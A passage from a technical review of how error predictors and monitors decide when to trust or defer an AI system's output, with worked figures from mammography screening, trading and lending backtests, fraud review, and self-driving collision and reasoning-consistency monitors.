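
2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the model's outline, B is the correct one, and the bars denote volume. If each outline encloses 100 ml and they share 90 ml, the score is 0.9.

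A new patient's scan has no correct outline to compare with, so a quality predictor has to estimate the score. It can measure how much several models' outlines differ, much as the Stanford monitor counts votes. Another method, reverse classification accuracy, treats the new outline as correct and uses it to train a small segmentation model. It then tests this model on older scans with known outlines. If the model fails on all of them, the new outline was probably poor.

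This task suits error prediction because a clinician can redraw a poor outline before anyone uses it. Checking a good outline takes time but seldom makes it worse. In the earlier formula, the repair rate r is therefore high and the harm d from false alarms is almost zero. With L = 100, c = 1, r = 0.95 and d = 0, the action threshold is about 1%, so even a monitor with many false alarms could be worth using.

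The Dice coefficient does not depend on where an error is. An outline that is slightly too large all around the liver can get the same score as one that is accurate except where the liver touches the bowel, but the two errors may affect a radiotherapy plan very differently. A test that measures only predicted Dice scores could therefore overstate how many harmful errors a monitor would catch.

### Choosing between the AI and a clinician

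Deferring to a clinician is worthwhile only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right about the case. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoDoC, a system built around that comparison. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It doesn't use the image, and it can work with a closed AI product as long as the product outputs a confidence score.

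CoDoC learns the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better. Suppose that a mammogram's score z is below the AI's cutoff, so the AI's output is "no cancer". The system defers to the clinician if

λ f₁(z) > (1 − λ) f₀(z).

Here f₁(z) is the share of all women with cancer who scored near z and were recalled by clinicians for more tests, and f₀(z) is the same share among women without cancer. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much detecting cancer matters relative to avoiding false recalls. If f₁ is 2% and f₀ is 1%, the system defers when λ is 0.5 but not when it is 0.25. A similar rule covers scores above the cutoff. Small datasets make these shares erratic, so CoDoC smooths them across neighbouring scores. Searching for the best cutoffs without smoothing did equally well on large datasets, but smoothing helped on a small one.

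The main test used mammograms that 25,856 women in England had between 2012 and 2015, including 414 women with a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. In the simulation, CoDoC either accepted the AI's output or sent the case through that whole process:

| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
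|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the setting that reduces false recalls, total recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings per mammogram fell from 2.1 to 0.7. This is the stronger result because cancer detection did not fall.

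The setting that detects more cancers would have found about 14 more than double reading but caused about 250 more false recalls. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the share of healthy women correctly cleared at this setting as "non-inferior", but their test allowed that share to drop by up to five percentage points. In a screening programme where nearly everyone is healthy, a five-point drop would mean almost 50 more false recalls per 1,000 women.

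The improvement was larger in a separate American test with another developer's AI. CoDoC correctly cleared 90.9% of women without cancer, compared with 84.5% for radiologists, and both detected 96.7% of cancers, or 29 of about 30. With so few cancers in the test set, one more missed cancer would have lowered the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

Deferral also helped when the AI was used on an unfamiliar population. The researchers applied the AI from the UK test to cases from an American screening centre, where it performed worse, and retrained only the deferral rule on local cases. CoDoC could then match the radiologists' cancer detection while lowering recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000. Retraining the rule takes less work than retraining the AI, but it still requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses.

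Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using records from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Deferring some cases to radiologists improved three of the products. The share of people without tuberculosis who were correctly cleared rose by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, while sensitivity stayed roughly the same. The two most accurate products did not improve, which may be the most informative result.

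To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by letting it use up to ten separate ranges of scores and tuning it directly on the test cases. This still produced almost no improvement. When the AI is much better than the radiologists, its confidence score may not identify any group of cases where they do better. A rule that used other information, such as the patient's symptoms, might still find such cases. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

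All these simulations reuse decisions that clinicians made while reading the normal flow of patients. Under CoDoC, clinicians would read fewer cases and a larger share of difficult ones, and they would know that the AI had passed each case to them. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that only a prospective study can measure the real gain.

### Later ways of dividing the work

RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch team's test of a simpler rule, in which the AI decides a case alone only when its estimate is certain. The team used 41,469 past mammograms from the national screening programme. The AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty for the most suspicious area. The researchers chose cutoffs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The AI's estimate was certain for 38% of the mammograms, and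 two radiologists read the rest. This led to 23.6 recalls and 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000, almost the same as the 23.9 and 6.7 under standard double reading.

The AI was also better at separating cancers from normal mammograms when it was certain, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain, so its uncertainty measure helped predict its errors. Under the hybrid strategy, the AI would have confidently missed only one cancer that the screening programme had caught, an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman. No radiologist would have looked at her mammogram. In the original screening, the first radiologist had also judged it normal, but the second had not, and arbitration led to a recall.

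The benefits would be uneven, because the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. The strategy would also leave about 19% of recall decisions to the AI alone, although most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. Recalls are a small share of all mammograms, so this would take little time.

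Some systems use a fixed rule to divide work between AI and doctors, without predicting errors. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways to share liver-cancer screening between AI and radiologists. In the best one, radiologists checked the cases in which one AI model had found no lesion or another had advised against a recall. Compared with the original procedure, this reduced radiologists' workload by 54.5% and produced fewer false positives, without meaningfully lowering sensitivity. Such a rule is a useful baseline because an error predictor adds value only if it chooses cases for review better than the rule does.

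In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) proposed predicting whether the radiologist will disagree with the AI. Hospitals can get the data for these predictions from ordinary use, because the final report shows which of the AI's findings the radiologist kept. If the system predicts disagreement about something urgent, such as a collapsed lung, the radiologist must answer yes or no before filing the report. If it predicts agreement, it automatically adds the AI's positive findings to the report, and the radiologist can remove them.

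Sanchez and colleagues used records of 9,775 patients from a Vietnamese hospital to estimate that this design would reduce the radiologist's work by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements about urgent findings went to a second reader. They assumed that a disagreement predictor would catch 80% of disagreements and wrongly flag 3% of agreements, but they had not trained one. They also estimated how much attention each finding would need. At their average disagreement rate of 6.5%, about a third of such a predictor's flags would be false alarms.

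Disagreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of AI error. One radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the cases, so a predictor trained on these records would mostly learn when that radiologist disagrees with the AI. If both missed a fracture, the case would be recorded as agreement, and the predictor would learn not to flag similar cases.

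## Backtests and past records in finance

Market prices soon show whether a forecast was right, so researchers can run a trading system on years of past prices and calculate what it would have earned. This test is called a backtest. A system with an error predictor can skip the trades that the predictor flags.

The earlier formula shows when skipping pays. Suppose a right call earns g, a wrong call loses g, and every trade costs k in fees and other expenses. A wrong trade then loses g + k, while skipping a right one gives up g − k. Skipping is better when the probability of error exceeds

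(g − k) / 2g.

Without trading costs, the threshold is 50%. If costs equal 10% of a typical price move, it falls to 45%.

### Meta-labeling

In *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, López de Prado (2017) argues that a trade's direction and size need separate models. The first model determines whether to buy or sell. The second predicts whether the first is right, and this prediction determines whether to trade and how much to stake. The 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* describes this method, called meta-labeling, in more detail.

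The second model learns from the first model's record. Hudson & Thames' *Meta Labeling (A Toy Example)* labels each of the first model's predictions 1 if it matched the outcome and 0 if it did not. To decide what counts as a match, López de Prado uses three "barriers" based on how a trader closes a position: a price at which to take the profit, a price at which to accept the loss, and a time limit. Whichever barrier is reached first determines the outcome.

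Hudson & Thames describe a version with a one-day limit and price barriers that widen when the market is volatile. For a $100 share that typically moves 2% a day, the labels could look like this:

| First model's call | What happens first | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Price reaches $102 | 1 |
| Buy | Price reaches $98 | 0 |
| Sell | Price reaches $98 | 1 |
| Sell | Price reaches $102 | 0 |
| Buy | Time runs out at $100.50 | 1 or 0, depending on the convention |

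In the last case, López de Prado prefers to label the trade by the sign of its return, which counts the call as right. But if trading costs more than 50 cents a share, the second model learns to approve a trade that loses money.

A trader might skip a trade with a 48% chance of success, stake a little at 55% and more at 80%. Setting stakes this way requires calibrated probabilities.

The first model can be a fixed rule, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one. Because such a rule is not trained, the second model can improve on it considerably, for instance by learning that the rule fails in volatile markets. A firm should still compare the pair with a single well-trained model.

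### A filter that blocks nearly every trade

Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, applied meta-labeling to Chronos, a general forecasting model that they fine-tuned on the share prices of 20 large American companies. A second network, trained on Chronos's forecasts, decided which ones to act on. They report results for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. In this table, precision is the share of calls that were right, and recall is the share of actual rises or falls that the system called:

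| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward calls, Chronos alone | 55% | 52% | 53% |
| Upward calls, with the filter | 70% | 7% | 13% |
| Downward calls, Chronos alone | 32% | 46% | 38% |
| Downward calls, with the filter | 83% | 4% | 8% |

(The 13% follows from the precision and recall beside it.) F1 fell sharply in both directions here, although López de Prado recommends meta-labeling to raise it.

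The percentages imply that for every 100 actual rises, Chronos made about 95 upward calls, of which 52 were right and 43 wrong. The filter kept ten of these calls, seven of them right, and blocked about 85. Of the blocked calls, 47% were wrong, compared with 45% of all upward calls, so a block was almost no indication that a call was wrong. Passing the filter was more informative, since only 30% of the calls it kept were wrong.

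If all price moves are the same size, the blocked calls were worth skipping only if trading costs exceeded about 6% of a move. With lower costs, acting on every upward call would have earned more in total than acting on only the ten best. Isufaj and colleagues report neither profits nor costs, so readers cannot tell which case applies. The 83% precision on downward calls may also be based on very few trades, because the system apparently acted on about 2% of forecasts, or five trades in a year of 250 trading days.

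### Abstention and trading costs

An older study, *Trading via Selective Classification* (Chalkidis and Savani, 2021), did include costs. Its systems predicted whether the prices of five metals would rise or fall in the next half hour, using data from 2011 to 2019. They abstained when the classifier's top probability was too low, the same plain confidence baseline as in the image experiments. Chalkidis and Savani trained each classifier on past data, chose its abstention threshold on the next two months and tested it on the six months after that.

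Abstaining raised accuracy for all 16 combinations of classifier and input data. The most accurate system improved from 53.7% to 56.5% by acting on 38% of the intervals. Chalkidis and Savani then charged each trade 0.3 ticks for slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. With this charge, 7 of the 16 abstaining systems made a profit, compared with 2 of the 16 that always traded. The most accurate system lost money, so abstaining can make a trading system more accurate without making it profitable.

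Fewer trades can also make a bad model look better. In *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison of Tick- and Minute-Based Information Bars for Cryptocurrency Markets* (2026), raising the confidence threshold from 0.55 to 0.65 cut a Bitcoin model's loss from 99.9% to 45.3%. The number of trades fell from 34,464 to 13,559, but the remaining trades still lost money on average, even without fees.

Reversing every call would have turned the 45.3% loss into a 52.9% gain, because the model mostly bet on falls during a period when Bitcoin's price rose about fourteenfold. Almost any system that bet on rises would have made money, so an error predictor that learned to distrust this model would have seemed more valuable than it was.

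### Predicting errors in stock rankings

In *When Alpha Breaks*, Sanderink (2026) tested a learned error predictor on a later period than the one used for development. The base model ranks up to 100 AI-linked American stocks by expected return. Its error on a stock is the distance, in percentiles, between the stock's predicted and actual places in the ranking. The error predictor is a second model that learns to predict this distance.

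The base model's 20-day rankings had a correlation of 0.072 with actual returns up to 2023, but only 0.010 from 2024 to early 2025. Its 60-day and 90-day rankings became slightly worse than random. The error predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.19 with the actual 20-day errors, so they gave some indication of which stocks the model would misrank.

Investing less where the predicted error was large reduced the stakes on the model's strongest recommendations and hurt performance. This is partly because extreme rankings have more room for error. If returns were completely random, a stock ranked first or last would miss its predicted place by 50 percentiles on average, and one ranked in the middle by only 25. The error predictor therefore rates extreme rankings as risky even when they are the most profitable ones to follow. Sanderink had more success capping only the most uncertain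 15% of positions, although the paper's abstract and introduction give different figures for the gain.

A separate monitor decided whether to trade on a given day, based on how accurate recent rankings had been. It predicted whether the ranking would work with an AUROC of 0.72 overall and 0.75 in the later period, and it abstained on 47% of days. A monitor based on general market volatility scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. This supports monitoring the model's own errors instead of market conditions. However, errors are discovered late, because nobody can check a 20-day forecast until 20 trading days have passed.

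A correct warning about the ranking did not necessarily mean that losses would follow. In the later period, a portfolio that bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest still performed strongly.

### Why backtests overstate the gains

A developer can rerun a backtest with different settings until one version looks good. López de Prado estimates that about 20 attempts are typically enough to find a worthless strategy that passes the usual 5% significance test. If I strategies have no real skill, the best of them will score about

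σ[(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/I) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ie))],

where σ is the spread of the scores, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return (above that of a safe investment) divided by its volatility. With five years of data, annual Sharpe ratios for worthless strategies have a spread of about 0.45. The best of 100 would then score about 1.1 by luck alone.

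Developers who add an error predictor can easily test 100 versions, for example by combining five thresholds, five sets of inputs and four types of model. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) explains that similar versions inflate the best backtest result less than the same number of independent ones. The inflation still grows as developers try more versions.

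López de Prado argues that meta-labeling limits overfitting because the second model cannot choose the direction of a trade. This removes one source of error, but a model that chooses which past trades to skip can still learn accidental features of the losing ones.

Overlapping labels can also leak test data into training. Two 20-day trades opened a day apart share 19 days of price changes, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the model has been trained on most of the price changes that determine the test result. López de Prado's remedy, called purging, removes training examples whose outcomes overlap in time with those in the test set. Nikolopoulos proposes testing the whole procedure on artificial prices that contain nothing predictable. The procedure is flawed if it still finds a winning strategy in those prices.

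Careful testing on past data can't ensure that a market will stay the same. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tuned a strategy for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares on two years of data, tested it on the next year, and repeated this twice. The Sharpe ratios for the three test years were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. The combined ratio of 0.64 comes almost entirely from the first year, and the strategy made only one trade in each of the other two.

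Some tests of error detection do not cover a change in market conditions. *Learning to Detect Symbolic Failure* (2026) trained a model to detect where the Black-Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing options, goes wrong. The simulated trades had Sharpe ratios of 1.48 to 2.00 after costs. However, the training and test data came from the same ten months, which included no financial crisis, and the profits may not persist, according to the paper.

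Backtests give stronger evidence when researchers fix the method before looking at the test data. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups* (2026) tests warnings that a trader whose positions others copy is about to suffer a large loss. The researchers compared six settings on one part of the data, allowed at most 10% false alarms among stable traders, and recorded their choice before looking at the test data. They also insist on reporting false alarms alongside lead time, because a monitor that flagged every trader would give early warning of every loss but be useless.

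### Trading models that lean the same way

A firm could use disagreement between several models as its error signal, as the Stanford monitor does for brain scans. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tests this with live predictions instead of a backtest. From February to November 2026, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each made daily predictions for 24 large stocks, mostly in technology, without seeing each other's answers.

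When all three models made a call on the same stock, they nearly always recommended buying it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, no better than a typical single model, whereas the majority of three independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

Disagreement among the models was almost useless as a warning of errors. In the 161 cases that Zhang breaks down by type of vote, the models split only three times, but the majority was wrong 59 times. Flagging every split would have caught two of those errors.

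The test excludes cases where a model gave a Hold, so it misses a milder form of disagreement. Sell made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls, compared with 1.8% of Claude's, yet Sell calls hardly appear in the cases where none of the three models gave a Hold. A monitor that counted a Hold as doubt might catch more errors. Zhang's data also cover only one market and one sharp fall, so the correlation could differ elsewhere.

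### Missing and late labels in lending

Lenders have a harder problem than traders, because their own decisions determine which errors they can see. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan that earns the lender $100 if they repay and loses $600 if they default. A model approves 800 of them:

| | Would repay | Would default | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 760 | 40 | Every outcome, eventually |
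| Refused | 120 | 80 | Nothing |

The model is wrong about 160 people, but the lender can discover only the 40 who default. The records used to train an error predictor therefore show an error rate of 5% instead of 16%, and every recorded error is an approval. If the developer counts refusals as correct because nothing contradicts them, the predictor learns never to flag a refusal.

Finding the other errors costs money. If the lender approves 20 of the 200 refused applicants at random, about 12 will repay and eight will default, for a net loss of $3,600. The lender would then estimate about 120 wrongful refusals in total, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be between about 80 and 155.

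Even a perfect count would not show that the lender should approve more people. In this example, a loan is profitable only if the risk of default is below 100/700, or about 14%. The refused applicants have a 40% risk, so refusing them as a group is sensible even though 60% of the refusals are wrong. An error predictor helps only if it can find a safer subgroup. For example, if 50 of the refused applicants have a steady income that the model did not use, and only five of them would default, the lender would earn $1,500 by approving all 50. The lender cannot use records of approved loans alone to confirm that such a group exists.

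Even the labels that lenders do get come late. Suppose only four of the 40 defaults happen in the first three months. A developer who trains an error predictor at that point will label the other 36 loans as correct approvals. Waiting a year gives accurate labels, but they describe last year's applicants, and the economy may have changed since then. Missed payments give an earlier signal, though some borrowers who miss one catch up later.

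### Fraud alerts and analysts' limited time

A bank can let a fraud model decide clear cases and defer doubtful ones to analysts, who can review only so many a day. The most doubtful payments are not always the best use of their time. In the earlier notation, the expected benefit of a review is

prL − c − (1 − p)d.

Suppose the model has approved three payments. Each review costs $3 and stops 80% of frauds. When the payment is genuine, a review does an average of $10 of harm, because analysts sometimes block honest customers.

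| Payment | Chance that approval is wrong | Expected benefit of review |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | $8 |
| $400 | 20% | $53 |
| $3,000 | 5% | $108 |

An analyst with time to review only one payment should choose the $3,000 one, even though it is the least likely to be fraudulent and would rank last by probability of error alone.

Limited time also raises the action threshold, because each review takes time from another case. If 400 payments are worth reviewing and analysts can handle 100, the bank should review the 100 with the highest expected benefit, or the highest benefit per minute if some cases take longer. The threshold has to change with the workload, because a fixed one would send analysts more cases than they can read during a wave of fraud. The repair rate r varies between analysts. Someone who is good at spotting stolen cards may be poor at recognising hijacked accounts, so the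 choice of analyst can matter as well as the choice of case.

To learn these differences, the bank needs cases with known outcomes, but fraud records have gaps like those in lending. A cardholder may take weeks to dispute a fraudulent payment, and the bank may never learn that a payment it blocked was genuine unless the customer complains. Reviewing a few unflagged payments at random would slowly reveal some missed fraud. If one in 1,000 of these payments is fraudulent, five reviews a day would find about one fraud every 200 days, even if analysts recognised every one. The bank could find missed fraud sooner by sampling riskier payments more often, then giving those results less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

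## Tests in simulated and recorded driving

A self-driving car makes a new plan several times a second, and each plan changes what its cameras record next. Researchers therefore use two kinds of test for monitors that flag errors. In an open-loop test, they replay recorded driving and compare the monitor's flags with known errors, but the flags have no effect on the car. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car follows its own plans, so an error can lead to a crash and a flag can prevent one.

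### Component errors and system failures

A driving monitor can try to predict either an error in one component, such as a missed object or a misplaced lane, or a failure of the whole car, such as a collision. Component errors often do no harm. If a car fails to detect a van parked on the far side of a junction, it may plan the same path anyway. If it loses track of a cyclist for one frame, it barely moves before detecting them again.

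The danger of an error depends on its position, type and size. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that missing a nearby pedestrian who is stepping into the road is far worse than missing a distant object, yet the usual accuracy measures count both equally. According to *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a missed object can cause the car to keep driving when it should brake, while detecting an object that does not exist can cause it to brake unnecessarily. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) puts the critical position error at about one metre, or half the width of a lane, because with an error that large the car may place another vehicle in the wrong lane.

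A driving model with good average accuracy can also make errors that cause a crash. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two models that predicted steering about equally well on recorded data. In simulation, one completed most of its trips, while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for such cases. The search found sets of perception errors that made the car break driving rules even though the perception output scored well on common measures.

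### Early failure predictors

In 2016, Daftry and colleagues built a drone monitor that predicted failures of a vision system. Kuhn and colleagues predicted disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over, which are closer to failures of the whole vehicle. Their 2020 method treated the driving system as a black box and used the vehicle's motion and the number of objects it had detected. Their 2021 method used the sequence of planned paths instead. Disengagements are an imperfect sign of danger, since a cautious driver may take over when no crash was coming.

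SelfOracle, also from 2020, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on images of normal driving, so SelfOracle needs no examples of failure. Because the autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, SelfOracle flags images with a high reconstruction error. It has the limits described earlier for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers now often use it as a baseline.

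### Predicting missed objects

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a monitor that predicts whether an object detector has missed any vehicle or person in a camera image. The monitor summarizes the detector's internal features at four depths, and a small attention network learns how much weight to give each depth. Keser and Knoll tested it with two detectors on two sets of driving images, KITTI and the larger, more varied BDD100K.

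The new monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for a monitor that used only the detector's confidence scores. The gains were 0.06 and 0.11 on KITTI but only 0.01 and 0.02 on BDD100K, where the images are more varied and confidence scores were again hard to improve on.

The monitor failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images with a missed object. The 3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the test with the lowest AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.72, a monitor that catches 97% of the bad images probably also flags more than half of the good ones. (Some apparent false alarms were gaps in the labels, such as distant vehicles that the detector had found but nobody had marked.)

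The reported scores also imply that more than half of the BDD100K images contained at least one missed object. Most of these misses must be harmless, because cars do not come close to crashing in half of all video frames. A car that stopped at every flag would be stationary much of the time. To be useful as a trigger, the monitor would have to distinguish the misses that affect the car's path.

### Are a driving model's internal signals necessary?

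Many monitors, including this one, use a model's internal state. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested whether this helps. They studied LaneSegNet, which draws a map of nearby lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds.

For each model they trained one monitor on internal data and another on information available from outside. For LaneSegNet, the outside information was the predicted lanes. For VAD, it was the planned path, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as a turn. They then combined the two kinds of data. The table gives AUROC:

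| Failure to predict | Internal data | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path on average more than 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding internal data brought no statistically clear gain for any type of failure. The internal data predicted errors well, but the outputs and the car's motion already carried the same information. With these methods, an outside company could therefore monitor a closed driving product about as well as its developer could. But the monitors were small, and a more elaborate one might extract more from the internal data.

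A weaker comparison would have made access to internal data look valuable. When failure was defined as a path error above 2 m or a collision, the internal data scored 0.844. That was higher than the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but the motion, planned path and command together scored 0.900.

A planned path can differ from the human driver's without being dangerous, for example because the car would drive a little slower. After three seconds, 79% of the plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's position, and 32% were more than a metre to one side. The outside monitor also received the planned path as input, which gave it an advantage in predicting path errors. Boundary contact and close passes are fairer tests because they depend on road and traffic data that the outside monitor did not have. They are also closer to real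 danger, and they were harder to predict.

Some of the high scores reflect easy distinctions between types of driving. The command alone predicted large errors in the car's final heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. When only sharply curved paths were compared, every monitor performed close to chance. A monitor that mostly detects turns would slow the car at every junction without identifying which turns will go wrong.

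The map monitors flagged about a third of all frames. Discarding those frames would have reduced the average lane error only from 0.50 m to about 0.43 m. This average excludes lanes that LaneSegNet did not draw.

### Predicting a collision within three seconds

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, predict failure of the whole car. They monitored Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor takes signals from four stages of the software:

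- perception: the position, heading and speed of each detected obstacle
- prediction: the path that each obstacle will probably take
- planning: the car's own intended path
- control: the steering, throttle and brake commands

A small network encodes each stage separately and merges the results into a description of the current frame. A second network combines the last ten frames into a risk score between 0 and 1. In training, a frame counts as unsafe if the car crashes within the next three seconds. The monitor takes about 6 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor.

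EvoEye then searches for scenarios that the monitor misjudges. It runs a simulated scenario and calculates the average gap between the monitor's risk scores and the correct labels (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). If the gap is large and EvoEye has tried few scenarios like it, EvoEye is more likely to try a similar one next, with slightly different speeds or positions. Otherwise, it is more likely to pick one at random. It retrains the monitor after every ten new scenarios.

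Cheng and colleagues used two situations, a highway where other cars cut in and an intersection with crossing traffic. They set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of safe frames. These are the results before the search for mistakes:

| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Frames that were unsafe | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| Recall of the best existing monitor | 31.8% | 52.5% |
| Recall of the new monitor | 47.0% | 76.3% |
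| Precision of the new monitor | 20.4% | 56.3% |

The gains of 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points are large, but the monitor still missed more than half of the unsafe frames on the highway. The best existing monitor was a set of safe-distance rules on the highway and SelfOracle at the intersection.

The search for mistakes raised recall to 53.9% on the highway and 77.6% at the intersection. Retraining on the same number of random scenarios gave 51.2% and 74.5%, so more than half of the highway gain may have come from having more data. The search helped more with crashes the original monitor had missed. On the highway, recall for those crashes rose from 25% to 40%, compared with 28% after retraining on random scenarios.

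Combining all four stages helped only a little. At a stricter threshold, a version that used only the predicted paths of other vehicles did slightly better than the full monitor in both situations, though results varied widely between training runs. The monitor also depends on Apollo's own list of obstacles, so a pedestrian that Apollo fails to detect is missing from the monitor's input too.

### From a 5% rate to alarms per hour

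A 5% false-positive rate would produce an average of one false flag per second of safe driving, because the rate applies to every frame. The intersection test had 92 crashes and 5,428 unsafe frames, or 59 frames for each three-second period, which implies about 20 frames per second. At that rate, an hour of safe driving contains 72,000 frames, and 5% of them is 3,600 false flags. The stricter 1% setting would reduce this to 720 an hour, but recall falls to 17.6% on the highway and 54.3% at the intersection.

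Flags on neighbouring frames often belong to the same event. If each false warning lasted one second, the 3,600 flags would amount to 180 separate alarms an hour. A system can also wait for several flags in a row before it acts. False flags are not independent, because each ten-frame input to the monitor shares nine frames with the next. Requiring three flags in a row would leave about nine false alarms an hour if false flags were independent, but 1,200 if they all came in runs of exactly three.

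Waiting for ten flags in a row (half a second) also means missing more crashes. On the highway, EvoEye's monitor raised at least one flag before 81% of crashes, but ten in a row before only 35%. For SelfOracle, the share fell from 97% to 12%, so many of its warnings were brief. At the intersection, EvoEye's monitor still raised ten flags in a row before 72% of crashes.

Precision would be far lower in ordinary driving because crashes are much rarer than in these tests, where a quarter of the highway scenarios and half of the intersection scenarios ended in one. If a car crashed once in 1,000 hours, the monitor would correctly flag at most about 60 frames in that time and falsely flag 3.6 million. Even with heavy smoothing, nearly all alarms would be false, so the response to an alarm would have to be mild enough to use often.

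With three flags in a row, the average lead time for the crashes it detected was 2.3 seconds on the highway and 2.5 seconds at the intersection. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 64 metres in 2.3 seconds, and hard braking (8 m/s²) can stop it in about 48 metres. Many of these warnings could therefore come early enough for automatic braking. Cheng and colleagues note that even three seconds may not be enough time to intervene, depending on speed, brakes and road conditions.

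### Comparing stated reasoning with the planned path

Some newer driving models write a short explanation, such as "Nudge left to overtake the lead vehicle," before they plan a path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) check whether the path carries out the stated manoeuvre, because a mismatch may mean something is wrong. They collected and hand-labelled 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia.

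A third of the explanations were unreliable. Most of these included a detail that the camera images did not support, such as a vehicle described as ahead when it was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes.

Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch was therefore a warning sign, although most of the mismatched paths were safe.

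To automate the check, Yu and colleagues asked a language model to score how well the car's path matched the explanation. Given only the path's coordinates, the model often mistook a bend in the road for a change of direction. In one case, the car was supposed to nudge left but ended up 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading because the road curved right. Within its lane, the car had moved left as the explanation stated, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre. When the researchers added the car's position in its lane, the best model's false positives fell from 15 to 4, and it detected 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18.

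Detecting unsafe paths is the more important test:

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | False alarms on safe paths | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-aware check, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 9 | 18 of 91 | not timed |
| Lane-aware check, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 of 9 | 21 of 91 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware check, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 of 9 | 32 of 91 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware check, Jev 1.14 | 7 of 9 | 38 of 91 | 0.10 s |
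| SelfOracle, better version | 3 of 9 | 16 of 91 | not timed |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Of the models the researchers timed, only Jev could roughly keep up. Jev gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, and it raised false alarms on 42% of the safe paths. With the slower Qwen model, requiring two mismatches in a row raised the precision of mismatch detection from 58% to 88% but lowered recall from 88% to 60%.

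These figures cover only the reliable explanations, which people selected by hand. The 50 unreliable ones came with another eight unsafe paths, so the automatic check was not tested on almost half of the unsafe paths in the collection. A working system would need a second monitor to judge whether explanations are reliable. The main test had only nine unsafe paths, so each detection changes recall by 11 percentage points.

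### When a flag controls the car

None of these studies let the monitor intervene, and Yu and colleagues state that their results do not show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes the usual design for acting on one, in which a verifier checks each plan from the main driving model and a recovery policy takes over when no plan passes. The two closed-loop tests below show what can happen after an alarm, although their monitors are based mainly on rules about distance and motion rather than learned error predictors.

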